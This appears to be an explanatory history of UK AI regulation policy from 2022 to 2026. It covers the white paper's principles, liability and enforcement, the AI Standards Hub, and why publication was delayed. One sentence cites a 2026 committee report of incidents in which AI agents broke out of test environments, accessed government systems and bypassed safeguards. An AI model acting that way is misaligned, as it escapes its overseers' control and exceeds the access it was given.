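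Recruitment is another difficult area, because no single regulator is in charge of hiring. In the white paper's example of a company that shortlists job applicants automatically, the ICO, the EHRC and the inspectorate for employment agencies would have to write guidance together. Sanchez-Graells, in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, thought the approach particularly unsuitable for AI in public services. On the general point, ministers replied that regulators and government would look for gaps together and might change regulators' remits or the law.

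The plan offered little to people harmed by AI systems. DCMS wrote that the principles were not "intended to create an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". The redress principle was therefore weaker than it looked, since it could protect only existing ways of challenging a decision. Some respondents wanted the principles to mention human rights explicitly. The government answered that regulators had to follow existing law anyway, and confirmed in the white paper that it would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage". This was an odd choice for a government that wanted to raise public trust. In a YouGov poll of 2,000 people for BCS in 2020, 53 per cent trusted no organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them.

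Exporters also worried about EU rules, which British companies must meet on what they sell in the EU, however light the rules are at home. Many respondents expected firms to follow the strictest rules, and warned that divergence could create more burdens than advantages. The government shared the concern and promised to press for compatible rules through the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. It could offer little more, because only the EU could exempt British firms from EU law. The lighter British rules would therefore have saved these exporters money only on products for the home market.

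DCMS also told regulators to focus on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" rather than "low or hypothetical" ones. This is sensible for most products, because firms should not have to pay to prevent purely speculative harms. It is a poor rule for rare but extreme harms, because regulators who wait for proof may not act until a disaster has happened. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made this case to the Commons inquiry. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, a summary of its evidence, it argued that extreme risks might need "more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation" as AI advanced.

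DCMS partly agreed. It planned to look out for long-term risks as well as immediate ones, but it made no regulator responsible for acting on them. Some of these risks have since become real. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, lists recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

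### What changed in the white paper

In the March 2023 white paper, the government kept the definition and basic design but cut the six principles to five by merging safety with security and reliability. That merger changed little, but other revisions mattered more, and some weakened the principles. In 2022 DCMS had insisted that legal liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person". The new accountability principle called only for "clear lines of accountability" and left regulators to determine who was accountable. The new transparency principle no longer mentioned a ban on unexplainable decisions. The fairness principle became more specific: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.

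Some respondents complained that the July 2022 paper took no position on who was liable. Some also wanted to place more of the burden on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, so that small companies would carry less. The government replied that regulators were best placed to begin allocating liability in their own sectors.

The government conceded more on enforcement. Some respondents feared that nobody could enforce non-statutory principles, and some regulators said they lacked the legal basis even to consider them. The government therefore expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". Regulators would have to show that they had considered each principle, but could still conclude that their field needed no action. The duty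 would not apply to companies, and ministers would drop it if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it.

The white paper also gave central government a larger role. In 2022 ministers had proposed only a small amount of central coordination, but they now planned central teams to monitor the framework, keep a register of AI risks, watch for new developments and support sandboxes. They again decided against a new AI regulator.

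By early December 2026 the UK still had no general AI law. Ministers had gone from adapting existing rules to promising new legislation, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts, but the closest they had come was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They tabled it on 19 October 2026 to help the government investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI and identified ten gaps, including no power to demand access to models or halt their deployment.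 On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on such systems because Britain might lose access to them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

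## What happened to AI policy in the autumn of 2022, and why was the white paper late?

Boris Johnson had already announced his resignation when DCMS asked for comments on the July 2022 paper. By the time comments closed in late September, Liz Truss had replaced him, and almost all the ministers who dealt with AI had changed. Truss resigned on 20 October and left office on the 25th, according to the Museum of the Prime Minister's *Liz Truss*. Rishi Sunak took over the same day.

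| Post | Under Johnson | Under Truss | Under Sunak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Boris Johnson, to 6 September 2022 | Liz Truss, 6 September to 25 October 2022 | Rishi Sunak, from 25 October 2022 |
| Secretary of State at DCMS | Nadine Dorries, 15 September 2021 to 6 September 2022 | Michelle Donelan, from 6 September 2022 | Donelan, to 7 February 2023, then at the new science department |
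| Secretary of State at BEIS | Kwasi Kwarteng, 8 January 2021 to 6 September 2022 | Jacob Rees-Mogg, 6 September to 25 October 2022 | Grant Shapps, 25 October 2022 to 7 February 2023 |
| Technology minister | Chris Philp, 17 September 2021 to 7 July 2022; Damian Collins, from 8 July 2022 | Collins, to 27 October 2022 | Paul Scully, from 27 October 2022, at the new science department from 7 February 2023 |
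| Defence procurement minister | Jeremy Quin, 13 February 2020 to 7 September 2022 | Alec Shelbrooke, 6 September to 26 October 2022 | Alex Chalk, from 26 October 2022 |

The dates for ministers below the prime minister come from the UK government's biographies of Nadine Dorries, Michelle Donelan, Kwasi Kwarteng, Jacob Rees-Mogg, Chris Philp, Damian Collins, Paul Scully, Jeremy Quin and Alec Shelbrooke, and from Parliament's pages on Grant Shapps and Alex Chalk. According to their biographies, Quin and Shelbrooke overlapped by a day.

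Sunak created the new science department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), on 7 February 2023 and broke up BEIS, as Times Higher Education's *Michelle Donelan to lead new science department in UK government* (2023) reported. Donelan was therefore in charge of AI regulation from Truss's first day until the white paper came out, although her department changed.

Defence had more continuity of leadership, because Ben Wallace remained Defence Secretary throughout. But the MOD's commands had until mid-December to respond formally to the Defence AI Strategy, and by then the department had its third procurement minister of the year.

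### The AI Standards Hub

Some of the work in the 2021 strategy continued through all this. The AI Standards Hub opened on 12 October 2022, in the sixth week of Truss's government, and was one of the first initiatives it publicly backed, according to Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022). Truss had inherited the project, whose pilot Philp had announced on 12 January as "the first step in delivering our new National AI Strategy".

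The Alan Turing Institute led the hub in partnership with the British Standards Institution (BSI), which represents the UK on the international and European bodies that write technical standards, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement. DCMS and the Office for AI supported them.

The hub was meant to help British companies, researchers, regulators and civil society groups understand standards, use them and take part in writing them. It did not write standards itself. This role mattered more after Brexit, because British ministers no longer had a vote on EU law but BSI still had a seat on the European standards bodies.

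Smith (2022), in *Launch of the AI Standards Hub*, lists four kinds of work:

- An "observatory" with two databases. The Standards Database covered published standards relevant to AI and others still in development, and the Policy Database held policy documents from around the world.
- A community, with online forums and live events. Users could open an account to follow particular standards and discuss them.
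- Training, through events and online courses on how standards are made.
- Research on AI standards, which the hub would share with the people working on them.

Ministers saw standards as a support for regulation, mainly through assurance. In *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the press release for the pilot, DCMS wrote that standards "give organisations a common basis for verifying AI". If every auditor uses a different test for bias, for example, buyers cannot compare the results. A regulator can also point firms to an agreed test as one way of meeting a general principle, instead of writing a detailed rule.

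Standards suited the July 2022 paper's preference for voluntary measures and had the same weakness, because a company that ignored one might lose customers but could not be fined for it. In May 2022, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, said he hoped the hub would move quickly on high-risk uses, but he also wanted standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring "to be enshrined in regulation".

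At the launch, Scott Steedman of BSI named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard then in preparation, as one of the most important for businesses of all sizes. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate shows that a company has sound procedures, not that a particular system is safe. The final version came out in December 2023.

The hub lasted longer than the departments that set it up. NPL later described it as doing the same four kinds of work, with DSIT as its sponsor instead of DCMS. The description gives no figures for the people the hub trained or the British experts who joined standards committees, so it is hard to judge whether the hub achieved its purpose of increasing British influence.

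### The assurance report and the Vallance review

At the beginning of December 2022, CDEI published *Industry Temperature Check*, a report on what helped and hindered the testing and auditing of AI. Its roadmap a year earlier had described the assurance market CDEI wanted. According to Linkomies, in *UK AI developments*, the new report covered three existing industries: recruitment and personnel management, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. The choice was useful because finance, unlike recruitment, has a powerful regulator of its own.

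In November the government had also asked Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser and national technology adviser, to review how Britain should regulate new technologies. He reported in March 2023, shortly before the white paper. Sanchez-Graells noted that the review supported the approach DCMS had outlined in July 2022. It therefore did not change the direction of policy, though it may have affected the timing.

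### The promised dates

The white paper made no visible progress that autumn. Ministers had originally promised it for early 2022. On 25 May 2022 Lord Parkinson, a DCMS minister, told the Lords that the government would publish it "later this year" (Parallel Parliament, 2022). He gave the same answer on 5 July, in an exchange about facial recognition (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Two days later Johnson announced that he would resign. In the July 2022 paper, DCMS narrowed the date to "towards the end of the year".

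On 20 October the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee announced an inquiry into the governance of AI and said it would examine the white paper, which it expected before the end of the year. Truss resigned a few hours later, as UKAuthority reported. The MPs wanted to know which bodies should oversee AI, how ordinary people could challenge automated decisions, and how British plans compared with those of other countries. Their chair, Greg Clark, said they looked forward to "examining the government's proposals in detail", according to Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* (2022).

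The detailed proposals did not exist by the committee's 25 November deadline for written evidence, so witnesses had to comment on the July 2022 paper instead. The committee was still questioning Donelan on 13 December 2023, more than eight months after the white paper came out, according to the UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

DCMS was still drafting the white paper when Linkomies wrote about CDEI's December report. On 20 February 2023, in a written parliamentary answer to an MP's question about the safety of "human-level machine learning systems", Scully said the Office for AI was "working at pace to develop a White Paper". He gave no publication date and no reason for the delay. He announced the paper's publication on 29 March in another written answer.

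Labour's Peter Kyle later complained in the Commons that the white paper had been "delayed for a whole year" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). He was right based on the original promise, but the white paper was only about three months later than the date given in the July 2022 paper.

### Ministerial turnover as an explanation

The obvious explanation for the delay is that ministers kept changing, and the best evidence for it comes from another DCMS policy. On 18 July 2022, the day the July 2022 paper came out, the government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have changed the data protection rules Britain had kept from the EU. MPs were due to hold their first main debate on the bill on 5 September, the day the Conservative Party announced that Truss had won its leadership election. Mark Spencer, the Leader of the House,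 told MPs that the debate would not take place, "to allow Ministers to consider the legislation further" (Parallel Parliament, 2022). His Labour counterpart, Thangam Debbonaire, asked whether the Culture Secretary no longer supported her own bill.

DCMS later confirmed, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament, that it had postponed the debate so that "new ministers" could consider the bill. They took six months, and on 8 March 2023 the government withdrew the bill and introduced a second version, much of it unchanged (Woodhouse, 2023, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*). Donelan said that her changes would reduce paperwork and let businesses keep using their existing arrangements for sending data abroad.

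In this case the government itself said that a change of leader had delayed a digital policy. Neither Spencer's statement nor the DCMS answer covers the AI white paper, so the case that the change of leader delayed it too rests on timing and on its resemblance to the bill. The resemblance is imperfect, because the bill was complete when ministers paused it, while the white paper was still at the consultation stage on 5 September, with three weeks left for comments. George Freeman's remark in February 2023 about the danger of legislating during "political turmoil" was about copyright, so it does not settle the question either.

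The larger problem with this explanation is that ministers had conceded most of the delay before the turnover. Johnson, Dorries, Kwarteng and Philp were all still in office when early 2022 passed without a white paper, and when Parkinson told the Lords in May to expect it "later this year". If the original deadline was the end of March 2022 and the revised one the end of December, ministers had already conceded nine months of the twelve-month delay when Truss became prime minister. Later turnover could account for the last three months at most, unless DCMS would otherwise have published before its revised deadline.

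An article on OxPol, published as Sunak took office, argued that the civil service had continued to develop AI policy throughout the turmoil. But its main example was the July 2022 paper, which came out seven weeks before Truss took over, so it is poor evidence about the autumn. The Standards Hub and the CDEI report are better examples, although neither required ministers to agree on how to regulate.

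### An unfinished policy

The best evidence about the first nine months comes from the Lords debate of 25 May 2022. Clement-Jones, an opposition peer, said the government still seemed to be arguing over whether to have general rules for AI or separate ones for each sector. He was describing a private discussion and did not name a source, but the reply from the minister, Parkinson, supports him. Parkinson said the government was considering "whether there is a need for a set of cross-cutting principles" and whether regulators needed new ways to coordinate.

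These were the central questions for the white paper to answer, and they were still open two months after the end of March. Parkinson did not say that this was why the paper was late, but it is the most convincing reason for the first part of the delay, because the government could hardly publish firm proposals before choosing between the main options. DCMS had chosen by July, when it proposed the six cross-sectoral principles.

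Once comments closed, DCMS had about three months to read the responses, write the white paper and get other departments to agree to it. That would have been a tight schedule even for a stable government, and some of the remaining questions were difficult, such as whether regulators should have a legal duty to consider the principles.

AI was a small part of the technology minister's job. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* lists the Office for AI among ten responsibilities, along with online harms, economic security and gambling. Racing Post's *Damian Collins to stay on at DCMS* reported in September 2022 that the department's main priority was understood to be the Online Safety Bill. It also described the gambling white paper as "long-delayed", so AI was not the only area in which DCMS was running late. By May 2022 the director of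 the Office for AI, Sana Khareghani, was leaving. The minister's other priorities and the change of director could each have slowed the drafting of the AI white paper, but these sources don't show that either did.

### The last three months

Three other events fall close enough to the end of 2022 to be possible causes.

The dates make the Vallance review a plausible reason for the delay. Ministers commissioned it in November, a few weeks before the white paper was due, and published the white paper in the same month as his report. Announcing a policy on AI would have been awkward while the chief scientific adviser was still working out how to regulate new technology. But this explanation is inferred from the order of events, and ministers could equally have fitted both into a timetable that had already slipped.

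Sunak announced DSIT more than five weeks after the end-of-year deadline, so the department's creation cannot explain why the government missed it. The change could have lengthened the remaining wait, because civil servants had to move and reorganise. It could also have shortened the wait by putting AI policy, which DCMS and BEIS had shared, under one Secretary of State. Donelan and Scully moved to DSIT with the work and published the white paper seven weeks after the announcement.

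OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the deadline, and public interest in AI grew quickly. On the eve of the white paper's publication, a government source told PoliticsHome that there had been more progress in recent months than in previous years, and that "the trick has been trying to find a framework that is really adaptable" (*Government Racing To Meet "Exponential" Pace Of AI Technology Development*, 2023). This is the closest of the three to direct evidence, because it comes from inside the government and concerns the drafting. But the source did not say that ChatGPT had delayed the paper, and DCMS had wanted an adaptable framework since July. If officials did rethink their plans that winter, they kept the basic design from July.
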